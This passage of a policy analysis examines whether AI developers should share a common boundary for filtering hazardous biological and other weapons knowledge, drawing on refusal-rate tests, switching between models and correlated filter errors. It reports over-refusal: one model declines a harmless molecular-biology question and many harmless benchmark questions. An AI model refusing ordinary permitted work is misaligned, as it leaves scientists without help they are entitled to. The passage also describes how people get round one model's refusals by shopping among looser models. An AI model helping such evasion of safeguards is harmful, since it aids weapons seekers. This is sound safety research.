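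Developers could use the seven outcomes as headings for a list of removal targets, but the policy's test is whether an experiment makes an agent more dangerous, and developers would have to judge facts instead. Scientists who track a virus as it evolves in the population don't make it more dangerous, yet they may learn the same thing about how it evades immunity as a team that altered it in a laboratory. The government can fund the first project and refuse the second. A filter can't separate them as neatly, because a model could learn the hazardous fact from either paper, and vaccine makers may need that fact.

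Reviewers of a research project can read the proposal, inspect the laboratory and question the scientists, whereas a filter has to classify hundreds of millions of documents from their text alone. Moving from lists to judgements about consequences may improve the oversight of research, but it makes the government's rules harder to turn into software.

The 2024 policy was in one respect closer to what a filter needs, because its definition of worrying research included work that "can be reasonably anticipated" to provide knowledge or information that someone could directly misapply (quoted on the University of Maine's page *Dual Use Research of Concern (DURC) and Pathogens with Enhanced Pandemic Potential*). Bloomfield and colleagues criticised the quoted phrase as vague and then used it in their own draft. The policy was in force for less than fifteen months, so a developer that had built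 its boundary on that definition would already have had to reconsider it.

The White House has not yet regulated the use of AI in biology, but its Office of Science and Technology Policy will convene a group of agencies to monitor developments where the two meet, including research done entirely on computers. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the policy does not ban the use of AI in hazardous biological projects. The group could eventually advise on training data, drawing on several agencies' expertise, but its stated task is to monitor.

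### How far experts agree about biological hazard

Nobody appears to have published a study in which biologists independently label the same texts as hazardous or harmless and then compare their answers, although the debate about a common boundary depends heavily on what the results would be. SecureBio's BioTIER test comes closest, since its specialists had to reach consensus on every question. It shows that a group working together can agree on several hundred examples, but not how often the members disagreed at first or whether a second group would have chosen the same examples.

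Research on related subjects suggests that agreement depends a lot on what the experts are judging. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), experts assessed the same papers on whether particular microbes cause cancer. On multiple-choice questions about the papers, they failed to agree at all in only 26 of 336 cases (7.7%). When they rated the papers on a scale, they all gave different ratings in 19 of 96 cases (19.8%), though most of those ratings were close together. They disagreed most about the cumulative score, which required them to combine several criteria into one judgement.

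This suggests that developers should ask labellers narrow questions, such as whether a passage gives a complete laboratory method, before asking how dangerous it is. But a filter has to turn the answers into a single decision to keep or delete the document, and these experts had the most trouble combining criteria. They were also judging the strength of evidence, for which scientists share many standards, whereas judging hazard involves guessing what an attacker could do with a text and deciding how much useful knowledge to sacrifice.

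*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) gives more reason for concern, because its experts were judging safety. Three experts rated AI replies to questions about mental health. Only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected real differences between the replies, and the rest came from disagreement and measurement error. The experts disagreed most on the items with the highest stakes. On four of the factors, they disagreed more than they would have by chance, so a reply one expert scored highly tended to get a low score from another.

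The usual remedy for unreliable ratings is to average more of them. Reliability runs from 0 to 1, and a single expert's rating here had a reliability of 0.27. If each expert's reliability is *r*, the average of *n* experts' ratings has a reliability of *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). Three experts would therefore reach about 0.52, and it would take eleven to reach 0.8, a common target. Having eleven specialists rate every document would be very expensive, but a developer needs them only for the examples used to train its classifier.

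Averaging works well if experts make random mistakes, but these experts disagreed on principle about what an AI should do for a person in distress. A larger panel's average would mostly have reflected how many members held each view. Biologists could divide in a similar way. A vaccine researcher and a biosecurity specialist might agree about everything in a paper and still disagree about whether a model should learn it. Whoever chose the panel would then strongly influence the boundary. However, mental health is very different from virology, and biologists may well agree more closely about detailed weapons protocols than therapists do about good advice.

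Testing expert agreement directly would cost little compared with training a frontier model. Researchers could give several hundred passages to virologists, vaccine developers and biosecurity specialists from different countries, and have each expert label them alone before any discussion. Most passages should come from near the likely boundary, because agreement on easy cases can hide complete disagreement on hard ones. If two experts each flag ten passages in a thousand and have none in common, they still agree on 98% of the passages. The researchers should therefore report how often two experts flag the same passage, and whether experts with the same background agree more with one another than with the rest.

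### Which fields are ready for a common line

American developers could soon adopt a common line for nuclear weapon design if the NNSA is willing to share its indicators with all of them and check their classifiers. The line would work best at first for monitoring conversations, since nobody has shown that the indicators can sort training data. It would leave out most of the information that makes nuclear facilities vulnerable, and radiological weapons would need a separate definition.

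Known chemical weapons are also a good candidate for a common line, because the Chemical Weapons Convention already lists the main toxic chemicals and their ingredients, although many of those ingredients have ordinary industrial uses. A common line is not feasible in cybersecurity for now, because defenders need much the same knowledge as attackers and both learn about new software flaws every day.

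In biology, developers could probably agree on a narrow core of detailed methods for making known weapons, since few legitimate users need such methods. They are unlikely to agree soon on dual-use virology, where the public benefits are large and no existing rule specifies which facts are too dangerous to teach a model. More meetings of experts might not settle that disagreement if it is about values. The Pathogen Data Board that Bloomfield and colleagues propose could settle it by issuing rulings, as the NNSA does for nuclear weapons, but it would have more trouble getting others to accept them. Most expertise on nuclear weapons is inside governments, while thousands of biologists in universities and companies know enough to dispute a ruling and would lose useful knowledge if it were wrong.

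## Whether users turn to the model with the loosest filter

Even if biologists accepted a ruling and a developer followed it exactly, a person who wanted the withheld knowledge would need only one other company's model that was available, capable enough to help, and loose enough to answer. If people can switch freely, one developer's strict boundary mainly moves dangerous requests to other models. Supporters of a common boundary conclude from this that developers have to tighten their restrictions together, while sceptics conclude that an agreement achieves little if some developers stay out.

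How much a strict boundary achieves depends on two quantities. Let *s* be the share of people who try another model after the first one turns them away, and *a* the share of those people who find a capable one with a loose filter. The strict boundary then stops a fraction 1 − *sa* of the people it turns away. If 80% switch and 90% of them succeed, it stops 28 in every 100, but if only 30% succeed, it stops 76. A fair amount of evidence is available about *a*, but very little about *s*.

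### Do people switch?

Nobody appears to have published a count of how often people try a second model after the first one refuses. A developer can see that a user stopped asking, but not where the user went next. The closest evidence comes from two trials that gave novices several models at once.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, set difficult biology problems for 57 people with little or no laboratory experience. Access to models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Of the people with models, 52% mentioned being unsure when they compared answers from different ones, so at least half made such comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most popular model and handled a third of all messages. Marshall and colleagues later found that Google's Gemini 2.5 models refused only about 9% to 12% of hazardous biology requests. Participants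 may have preferred Gemini for other reasons, but its safeguards gave them little reason to switch to another model.

The trial's best-known figure is that 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty with the safeguards. Zhang and colleagues got this figure by using software to search participants' written comments for complaints, so anyone who met a refusal and switched to another model without mentioning it would count as having had no difficulty. The software also found mentions of refusals from 25% of participants with models and 22% of those without them, which suggests that it poorly measured how often models refused.

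The second trial took place in a real laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 77 novices free use of models from three companies for eight weeks, while 76 others had only the internet. OpenAI's models accounted for 41.7% of the text generated, Google's for 32.6% and Anthropic's for 25.7%. The researchers had arranged for the models to run without their safety classifiers, so the trial can't show whether people switch because of a refusal.

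Users may be less likely to switch models when filtering has removed the knowledge than when the model refuses to answer. Zhang and colleagues observe that a determined user can easily recognise a refusal as a safeguard and may look for another route, whereas a plausible wrong answer can waste that user's time. A model that lacks the knowledge will often give a poor answer instead of refusing, and a novice may not notice. This protection is far from complete, since 83% of the participants with models tried to verify what they were told. Filtering can also harm honest users, who may rely on the same poor answers.

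The safest assumption is that *s* is close to one for someone seriously trying to build a weapon, because trying a second model takes minutes and the rest of the project would take months. A single refusal probably stops only the least committed people, few of whom would have got far anyway.

### Is one loose model enough?

Marshall and colleagues tested what they call "model shopping" by counting how many of their 398 dangerous or dual-use requests at least one of several models would answer. The loosest model in their panel, an older open-weight one, answered 379 (95.2%) on its own. Adding a second loose model raised the total to 384, and six models together answered 388, leaving ten that no model answered.

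Extra models add so little because a strict model tends to refuse whatever a looser one refuses, and more. So a person who has found the loosest model gains little from trying others, and a developer that tightens a moderately strict model barely changes what the public can obtain.

Leaving out the loose open-weight models changes the result. In July 2026, Marshall and colleagues combined four leading closed models, one each from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which together answered about 60% of the requests. Claude Opus 4.8 added nothing to the total, but using Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20 alongside GPT-5.5 produced 9.3% more answers than GPT-5.5 alone. Closed developers could remove those gaps between their models by agreeing on a line, but the 60% would fall much further if all their models answered as few requests as Claude.

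These figures are an upper limit on the help available. The test measured only how often models refused, and the researchers counted any substantive response as an answer, whether or not it was correct.

### How far behind are the looser models?

Every open-weight model in that panel refused fewer than half of the hazardous requests, so the looser models are mostly open-weight. Whether they are capable enough depends largely on how far they lag behind the best closed models.

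The best estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones are for cybersecurity. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) reports that in mid-2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, put open-weight models four to seven months behind on cyber skills, down from a gap of six to ten months. On the research group Epoch AI's cyber index, the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scores where the closed frontier stood six to seven months earlier, according to Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. For general ability, Bengio and colleagues put the gap at less than a year.

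There seems to be no equivalent figure in months for biology, and test scores give mixed evidence. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that when OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, the larger model scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's closed frontier model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge. DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 did about as well. But the best models on that test were all within five points of human experts' estimated score, and a test on which every strong model does well may not reveal real differences. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss still fell short of OpenAI's o3 on biological risk overall, even after they trained it to be as dangerous as possible. Since o3 was then four months old, gpt-oss was at least that far behind.

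How much a lag matters depends on the level of capability at which models become dangerous. The laboratory trial suggests that the frontier models of mid-2025 had not clearly reached that level. In the trial, 5.2% of the novices with models completed the core sequence of tasks, against 6.6% of those without. Hong and colleagues caution that so few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The novices with models also tended to get further through the steps.

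An open-weight model as good as the ones in that trial might therefore give a novice little practical help. But open-weight models should be well past that level by December 2026. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reexamined the participants' transcripts and found that the 2025 models had often given incorrect advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments. Models from 2026 are more accurate. If the gap in biology resembles the gap in cybersecurity, the best open-weight models now match closed ones from the first half of 2026, and the trial is weak evidence of how much those models can help.

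### The commercial penalty for strictness

Legitimate users switch too, and their reasons are easier to document. For *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), the researchers Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick asked six models how a soap-like plant compound breaks open human cells in a patient's sample, which makes microbial DNA easier to find. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Quick, a molecular biologist who wrote the question, graded the other answers. The table gives each model's best run.

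| Model | Weights | Grade | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Open | 85% | $0.99 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 85% | $0.05 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 75% | $2.15 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 75% | $0.36 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | Open | 70% | $0.07 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | Refused | $0.02 |

The comparison used one question and one grader, and the open models did not all run at the same settings as Claude. But switching models was easy. Constantinides and Quick reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many models through one account, and the whole comparison cost $4.59. They advise researchers whose field Anthropic's classifier treats as risky to keep a backup model. Anyone who wants to cause harm could switch the same way, just as cheaply.

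SecureBio's regular tests suggest that such refusals are common near the boundary. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the test's 144 harmless questions on October 29, 2026, while xAI's Grok 4.7 answered between 97% and 99% that autumn. The test deliberately includes many harmless questions that are close to dangerous subjects, so a typical biology student would get far fewer refusals.

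A developer loses almost no income when a would-be attacker switches to a model with a looser filter, but when a virologist switches, it loses a subscription and perhaps the rest of the laboratory's business. Sales figures therefore reflect the income lost to strict filtering, but not whether the filtering keeps anyone from building a weapon. The size of the loss is unclear because no developer has published a figure, though biologists working near the boundary are probably a small share of any large company's customers.

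A developer doesn't have to give up safety to win those customers back. Within a week, the share of harmless questions that Opus 5.5 answered rose from 37.3% to 56.7%, and it still refused about 99% of the hazardous ones. SecureBio traces the change to the separate software that blocks requests. Grok's refusal rate for hazardous requests, by contrast, fell from 88.5% to about 80% in roughly a month, while it answered slightly more of the harmless ones.

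An overly strict filter on training data takes longer to correct than overly strict blocking software. Anthropic could adjust its blocking software in days, but a company that had filtered out too much virology would have to train its model further on the missing material, and might lose customers before it finished. Strict filtering is therefore commercially riskier than strict refusal, even if both leave the same questions unanswered.

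### What developers may do if a rival is looser

Some safety frameworks allow a company to weaken its safeguards in response to a rival's looser ones. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that type of risk. It may do so only if it judges that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained a similar provision in 2025, before the company rewrote the policy. Google's condition about other organisations adopting similar protocols is less specific.

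These clauses follow from the switching argument. If a dangerous answer is already available elsewhere, withholding it protects few people and still inconveniences legitimate users. This reasoning is sound only when the rival's model is a real substitute. A more accurate model can still add danger if the rival's model answers every question but gets the difficult steps wrong, and the BioTIER results show how easily a test of refusals could confuse the two models. OpenAI's framework requires rigorous confirmation that the rival's system is highly capable, but OpenAI itself decides whether the evidence is good enough.

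The clauses cover safeguards in general and were not written for training data filters, which are easier to loosen than to tighten. A developer can loosen a filter at fairly low cost by training a finished model on the excluded material, but tightening one requires a new training run. A company that had restored the knowledge could not simply remove it if the rival later improved its safeguards.

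A common boundary would make participants less likely to trigger such a clause, but it would not stop other developers from triggering one. Reflection AI has already justified releasing Beam by comparing it with other open-weight models, most of which come from companies that would be outside an agreement among the largest US developers.

### What an agreement buys if some developers stay outside

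An agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum would not bind xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, or start-ups such as Reflection. It also would not bind Mistral in France, or DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba in China.

Developers outside a shared agreement don't always have looser models. In July 2026 Grok 4.20 refused 68% of the hazardous requests in BioTIER, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused 52.3%. Moonshot filtered cyber-related data from a recent model, though no agreement required it to. Open-weight models already in circulation are a harder problem because developers can't recall them. Even if every company signed an agreement, people could keep using the loose models they had already downloaded.

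A partial agreement can delay the spread of abilities that loosely filtered models don't yet have. Suppose the Forum's members are the first to train models that could guide a novice through some dangerous procedure, and they all filter out the necessary knowledge. The novice then has to wait for a developer outside the agreement to catch up. If the best loosely filtered model is six months behind, the delay is six months. If xAI stays out, keeps the knowledge in and is only two months behind, the delay is two months. If one member at the frontier keeps the knowledge in, there is no delay. A developer that filters alone usually achieves no delay either, which is the best reason for the leading companies to act together even when they can't bring in everyone else.

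In Commey's model, withholding an ability delays only those who have no other route to it. A well-funded group may steal a model or buy access through intermediaries, so it waits less than an amateur does. Defenders may also wait longer than such a group, since a public laboratory can't steal a model. This is less of a concern if developers give vetted laboratories the knowledge they remove for everyone else.

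The delay is useful only if defenders finish preparing before attackers get the ability. Let defenders need 1/*μ* years on average to put a protection in place, let attackers need 1/*λ* years to find their own route, and let a loose public model appear after *τ* years. If the first two times are random with a constant chance per day, the probability that defenders finish first is

*μ* / (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*)).

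Commey uses an illustrative average of just over a year for the time sophisticated attackers need. On that assumption, and with a six-month delay, defenders who can prepare in three months finish first about 74% of the time, compared with about 18% for defenders who need two years. Software companies can often fix a flaw within weeks, whereas developing a vaccine or building the capacity to make one can take years. Six months is therefore worth more in cybersecurity than in biology, but cybersecurity is also where developers are least able to agree on a line.

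The case for the agreement is stronger for amateurs. They have few other routes to the knowledge, so they would face nearly the whole delay, and the companies' thresholds for biological weapons mostly describe people like them. The delay would be shorter for an amateur who already had the hazardous documents and could paste them into a filtered model.

Under an agreement, members would no longer lose scientists to one another over the shared part of the boundary, but they could still lose them to outsiders. The four rival developers whose models answered Constantinides and Quick are all Chinese companies outside the Forum. If every member removed dual-use virology at once, a virologist who now moves from Claude to another American model would have to move to one of the Chinese models instead. Removing only detailed weapons protocols would drive away very few scientists, because hardly any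 need them for their work.

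## Whether one shared error is worse than many separate ones

Any boundary will let some hazardous material through and remove some harmless material. Critics of a common boundary object that a single oversight would leave the same gap in every model, whereas separate boundaries would have gaps in different places. Simple arithmetic suggests that they are mostly wrong about people seeking harm but mostly right about scientists.

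### What each kind of mistake costs

Suppose five developers each have a 10% chance of overlooking a certain hazardous item, and their mistakes are independent. A person who uses one model has a 10% chance of finding the item. A person who tries all five fails only if every developer caught it, which has a 59% chance (0.9⁵), so this person has a 41% chance of finding it. If the developers share a boundary that is just as error-prone, the chance is 10% no matter how many models a person tries.

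More generally, let *n* be the number of developers, *p* the chance that each overlooks the item, and *s* the share of people seeking harm who try every model. With separate boundaries, the chance that such a person finds the item is

(1 − *s*)*p* + *s*(1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*).

With a common boundary, the chance that someone seeking hazardous knowledge gets it from a model is *p*. If half of these people try every model, the chance is 25% with separate boundaries and 10% with a common one. Among people seriously trying to build a weapon, the share who try every model, *s*, is probably close to one.

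The formula describes one person's chances, so it may understate the problem with separate boundaries. For a weapon that could kill thousands, whether anyone succeeds matters more than how many people do. If people seeking harm are spread across all five models, there is a 41% chance that at least one of them has access to the item, even if nobody switches models.

The same calculation gives the opposite result for over-removal. Suppose five developers each wrongly remove 10% of 100,000 harmless items. A common boundary would remove the same 10,000 items from all five models, while separate boundaries with independent errors would remove only about one item from all five. Separate boundaries help only scientists who try other models, since a scientist who uses one model loses 10% of the items either way.

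Sah and Stiglitz (1985) analysed a general version of this trade-off in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*. They compared an organisation in which either of two managers can approve a project with one in which both must agree. If each manager independently approves 90% of good projects and 10% of bad ones, requiring one approval lets through 99% of the good projects and 19% of the bad ones, while requiring both lets through 81% and 1%. They showed that the better choice depends on whether the projects the managers disagree about are worth doing on average. If they are, one approval should be enough.

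Separate boundaries work like the organisation that needs only one approval, because knowledge reaches the public if any one developer lets it through. Suppose 99 of every 100 items near the boundary are harmless and one is hazardous. Scientists who try all five models would get about ten more of the harmless items under separate boundaries than under a common one, but a determined attacker's chance of finding the hazardous item would be 31 percentage points higher. Separate boundaries are then better unless the hazardous item does more than about 32 times as much harm as a harmless item does good. A detailed method for making a known weapon almost certainly exceeds that ratio, but many disputed facts in virology may not.

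This problem can arise even among careful developers with good intentions. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) applies the same formula to well-meaning people who can each take an action that affects everyone. In its example, each person's estimate of the action's value contains a random error, and the action is in fact harmful by one standard deviation of that error. One person acting alone would wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about half.

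Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position could discuss the decision or each become more cautious. In their model, each person in a group of two should act only if the action looks beneficial by about half a standard deviation, and each person in a group of four only if it looks beneficial by a full standard deviation. By this reasoning, developers could keep separate boundaries and leave out any knowledge that seemed only slightly worth including. That would narrow the gaps that attackers could exploit without requiring developers to agree on a shared boundary, but it would also remove more harmless material, and it would fail if one developer didn't cooperate.

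### Why different safeguards are not always safer

Engineers often prefer safeguards that differ from one another because they are unlikely to fail together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes this principle, defence in depth, as having several protections so that safety holds even if some fail. The Frontier Model Forum likewise recommends layers of imperfect safeguards that fail independently. If a developer's filter, refusal training and monitoring each fail independently 10% of the time, about one in a thousand dangerous requests will get past all three.

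An attacker has to get past all of those safeguards, so adding a different one to the same model makes an attack harder. But when five developers each have their own filter, an attacker needs a gap in only one, so adding another model with a different filter gives the attacker another chance. It also gives scientists another chance to get an answer when one filter wrongly blocks their question.

Developers can share a boundary and still keep some of their safeguards independent. If a company built both its filter and its monitoring software from the shared list, a subject missing from the list would get past both. If the list had a 10% chance of omitting a subject, both layers would fail 10% of the time, compared with 1% if the company had developed its monitoring rules independently with the same chance of omission. Sharing a filter is therefore less risky if each company keeps its own monitoring,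 which isn't possible with open-weight models.

### What research on shared algorithms has found

Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. The name comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a crop if every field grows the same variety. Most of the research is about hiring, where one algorithm could shut an applicant out of every job.

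Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared algorithm can do harm even when nothing unexpected happens. In their model, two firms take turns, in random order, to hire the best remaining candidate. Each can use its own ranking or a more accurate shared one. They proved that, under fairly general conditions, there is a level of accuracy at which each firm does best by choosing the shared ranking, although together they would hire better people if both used their own. When both use the shared ranking, the second firm takes the next name on the list, whereas its own ranking would have added new information.

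Something similar could happen with filters. Suppose a shared filter wrongly removes only 5% of harmless items, half as many as each developer's own. Every developer has a good reason to adopt it, because it improves their model. But a scientist who tries all five models now finds a harmless item missing from all of them 5% of the time, instead of 0.001% with five independent filters. This conflict doesn't arise for hazardous items, because a more accurate shared filter also leaves less for attackers to find.

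A common boundary can reduce the total amount of knowledge available, even though a common hiring algorithm may not reduce the number of jobs. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes from a model of a hiring market that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one whether or not firms share an algorithm. This argument doesn't apply to knowledge, because a model can answer one scientist without denying the answer to another.

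Two other points from Hedden and Raghavan do apply here. A single system may make faults easier to find and correct, since every bad outcome traces back to it. It may also be easier to game, since everyone has the same target. Someone who found a gap in a common filter would know that every participating model had it.

### How independent developers' errors are

The 41% and 0.001% figures are both based on the assumption that developers make unrelated mistakes. One of the few tests of this assumption on real safeguards comes from software that screens orders for synthetic DNA. Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset for assessing baseline nucleic acid sequence screening*, ran six such tools on 499 hazardous and 500 harmless DNA fragments without revealing which were which. Individual tools missed between 0.2% and 4.8% of the hazardous fragments,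 or 1.5% on average. In total, 43 hazardous fragments (8.6%) were missed by at least one tool, very close to the 9.0% expected if the tools' errors were independent.

The results for harmless fragments also fit the arithmetic. The tools wrongly flagged about 1% of these on average, but no more than two tools flagged the same one, so every harmless fragment passed at least four. The tools use different software and databases, yet all aim to follow the same US government guidance. This suggests developers who share only a written definition could still make largely independent mistakes, with both the benefits and the drawbacks of separate boundaries. But Laird and colleagues chose fragments whose status they thought was clear, and documents about virology are much harder to classify.

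When decision-makers use the same supplier, as several AI developers have done with SecureBio's topic lists, they are more likely to make the same errors. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues studied about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that screened candidates with algorithms from one company, pymetrics. The company used 555 models, trained with employers' own staff as examples of good candidates, but judged applicants by largely the same online games. Among people who applied for ten positions, the algorithms rejected 4% from all ten, more than expected by chance. In a simulation, applicants needed 25 applications to reduce their risk of being rejected from every position below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

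The researchers also analysed an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies, which didn't all use one supplier. Total rejections were about as common as they would be if the companies had decided independently. The two datasets differ in many other ways, including the types of job, so the supplier may not explain the whole difference.

A controlled experiment supports this. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) trained groups of models either on the same examples or on different examples from the same source. They divided the share of people whom every model misclassified by the share expected if the errors were independent. Sharing examples generally raised this ratio, although the individual models' error rates hardly changed. An auditor who tested developers' filters one at a time could therefore miss the effect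 of shared labelled examples. Sharing a large pretrained model had mixed effects, and in tests on photographs, joint failures were less common than when each model was trained from scratch.

Language models are another source of shared mistakes, because developers use them to label documents for filters. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions and of 71 models to 14,042. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time in the larger group of models and 60% in the smaller one. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have agreed 13% and 33% of the time. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies, so frontier developers' labelling models may be especially likely to make the same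 mistakes.

The same researchers simulated a version of the over-removal problem. They had language models rank real résumés for up to 20 firms, each of which interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms using a variety of models, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. Independent rankings would have left out 0.3%. Some of the applicants who got no interview may have been unsuitable, so error may not explain the whole difference.

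*The Oracle's Fingerprint* gives a figure that can go into the arithmetic. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means perfectly matched. Among human forecasters the figure is typically 0.1 to 0.3. To see what this would mean for filters, let *c* be the correlation between developers' errors, and suppose that all five make the same decision with probability *c* and decide independently otherwise. A person who tries every model then finds the hazardous item with probability

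*cp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*),

and a harmless item is missing from every model with probability *cp* + (1 − *c*)*p*^*n*.

| Correlation between developers' errors | Hazardous item is in at least one model | Harmless item is missing from all five |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 41% | 0.001% |
| 0.2 (similar to human forecasters) | 35% | 2% |
| 0.77 (similar to the three language models) | 17% | 8% |
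| 1 (same as a common boundary) | 10% | 10% |

A correlation of 0.2 reduces the attacker's chance only slightly, but it makes a harmless item about 2,000 times as likely to be removed by every developer. The main benefit of separate boundaries is therefore easily lost. If filters' errors were as similar as the language models' forecasts, scientists would already face most of the disadvantages of a common boundary, and attackers would still do better than under a common one.

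Nobody has published how strongly the errors of real developers' filters correlate, and forecasting is a very different task from filtering. Models can also fail together because a question is hard, even if they have little in common. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by comparing the matching wrong answers of each pair of models with what the other models' errors on the same questions would predict. An auditor could use a similar method on filters. The fact that two filters come from different companies is weak evidence that their errors are independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), discussing AI-written software, observes that different companies train on overlapping public text and test their models in similar ways.

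### Whether a joint filter would make fewer mistakes

The example so far has given the common boundary the same 10% error rate as each developer's own. A committee could do much better by combining several independent judgements. Suppose the five developers build their own filters and agree on a rule for merging them. If the filters' errors are independent, the accuracy of the merged filter depends heavily on the rule.

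| Arrangement | Hazardous item is in at least one model | Harmless item is missing from all five |
|---|---|---|
| Separate boundaries | 41% | 0.001% |
| Everyone adopts one developer's filter | 10% | 10% |
| Everyone removes what at least three filters flag | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Everyone removes what any filter flags | 0.001% | 41% |

Taking a majority vote among developers' filters is far better than adopting one developer's filter, both for limiting attackers' chances and for preserving scientists' access. Hedden and Raghavan argue similarly that, in hiring, a single system built from many different algorithms can match or beat the same algorithms used separately, although they doubt firms could easily build one. Removing whatever any filter flags would stop nearly every hazardous item, but it would let the most cautious developer set the limit for every model. Bostrom and colleagues describe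 this as the reverse of the problem they study, since any member of the group can spoil something useful for everyone.

Evidence on voting is mixed because errors are not always independent. In the test of DNA screening tools, a majority vote classified all 999 fragments correctly. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 language models and found that the majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Voting did worse because models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Still, on 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right, so a lawyer who could recognise the right answer would have gained a lot from consulting several models.

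With a correlation of 0.77, a majority vote among the five filters would reduce the error rate only from 10% to about 8%. Developers would gain more from combining filters that work differently than from combining five versions of the same method. For example, they could combine a filter based on keywords, one trained on expert labels and one that uses a language model. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites research in which combining AI models made software more reliable, but by less than half as much as if the models' errors had been independent. The gain depended mainly on which models the researchers combined.

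A committee could also do worse than a single developer. Its members might compromise on a vague definition, or leave out a subject because one company's customers need it. Even so, its boundary would have to miss many hazardous items before determined attackers benefited. If they all try every model, a common boundary leaves them worse off as long as it misses fewer than 41% of hazardous items. If only half of them do, the limit is 25%. Both limits assume that separate developers' errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.77 and all attackers try every model, the limit falls to 17%.

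For scientists who try every model, the committee would have to remove fewer than 0.001% of harmless items to match five independent boundaries, or fewer than 2% if the developers' errors had a correlation of 0.2. Committees may well remove too much, because the public would blame them for a missed weapons protocol but would probably never hear about a deleted virology paper.

### When the most capable model has the gap

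The calculation assumes that all five models are equally useful to an attacker, which they aren't. If only the most capable model could guide someone through a dangerous procedure, a common boundary would offer no advantage, because the chance that this model has the gap is 10% under either arrangement. If two models are capable enough, separate boundaries give a determined attacker a 19% chance of finding the gap, compared with 41% for five. The case for a common boundary therefore becomes stronger as more developers reach a dangerous level of capability.

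A gap in a common boundary also affects every model, including the most capable. When separate boundaries let an item through somewhere, the most capable model has that gap only about a quarter of the time. An attacker who finds a gap in a common boundary is therefore likely to get better help. Separate boundaries expose more items, but often through weaker models.

Common failures also affect many people at once. If nobody switches and the five companies have equal numbers of users, the average share of people with access to a hazardous item is 10% under both arrangements. But the chance that everybody has access is 10% with a common boundary, which otherwise gives nobody access, and 0.001% with separate boundaries. This difference matters if authorities could handle a few dangerous users but not many at once, as might happen with small chemical attacks. It matters less for a pathogen that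 one successful user could turn into a pandemic.

### Finding the gaps

Developers with separate boundaries can also compare them to find mistakes, an advantage that the arithmetic leaves out. Suppose two developers independently list hazardous items. Each list has 90 items, and 81 appear on both. The second developer found 81 of the first developer's 90 items, or 90%, so its own 90 items are probably about 90% of the total, which would be about 100. Together the lists contain 99 different items, so the developers can estimate that they have both missed one. If they tend to miss the same items, the true number is higher. They could not make this estimate from a single list.

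Comparison also helps with over-removal. An earlier version of one of the DNA screening tools misclassified 138 fragments that none of the six current tools got wrong. Its makers took part in consensus exercises with other developers, and after they harmonised its database, it became as accurate as the others. The tools remained separate products, so the improvement didn't require shared software.

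Comparing boundaries helps developers find omissions only if they drew those boundaries independently. If they all start from one supplier's list, they will tend to overlook the same subjects, and their agreement will look like evidence that the list is complete. A group that wants a common boundary would do better to have several teams draft it separately, settle disagreements with outside specialists, and keep at least one team working from scratch to check later versions.

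## Whether common standards raise or cap safeguards: evidence from other industries

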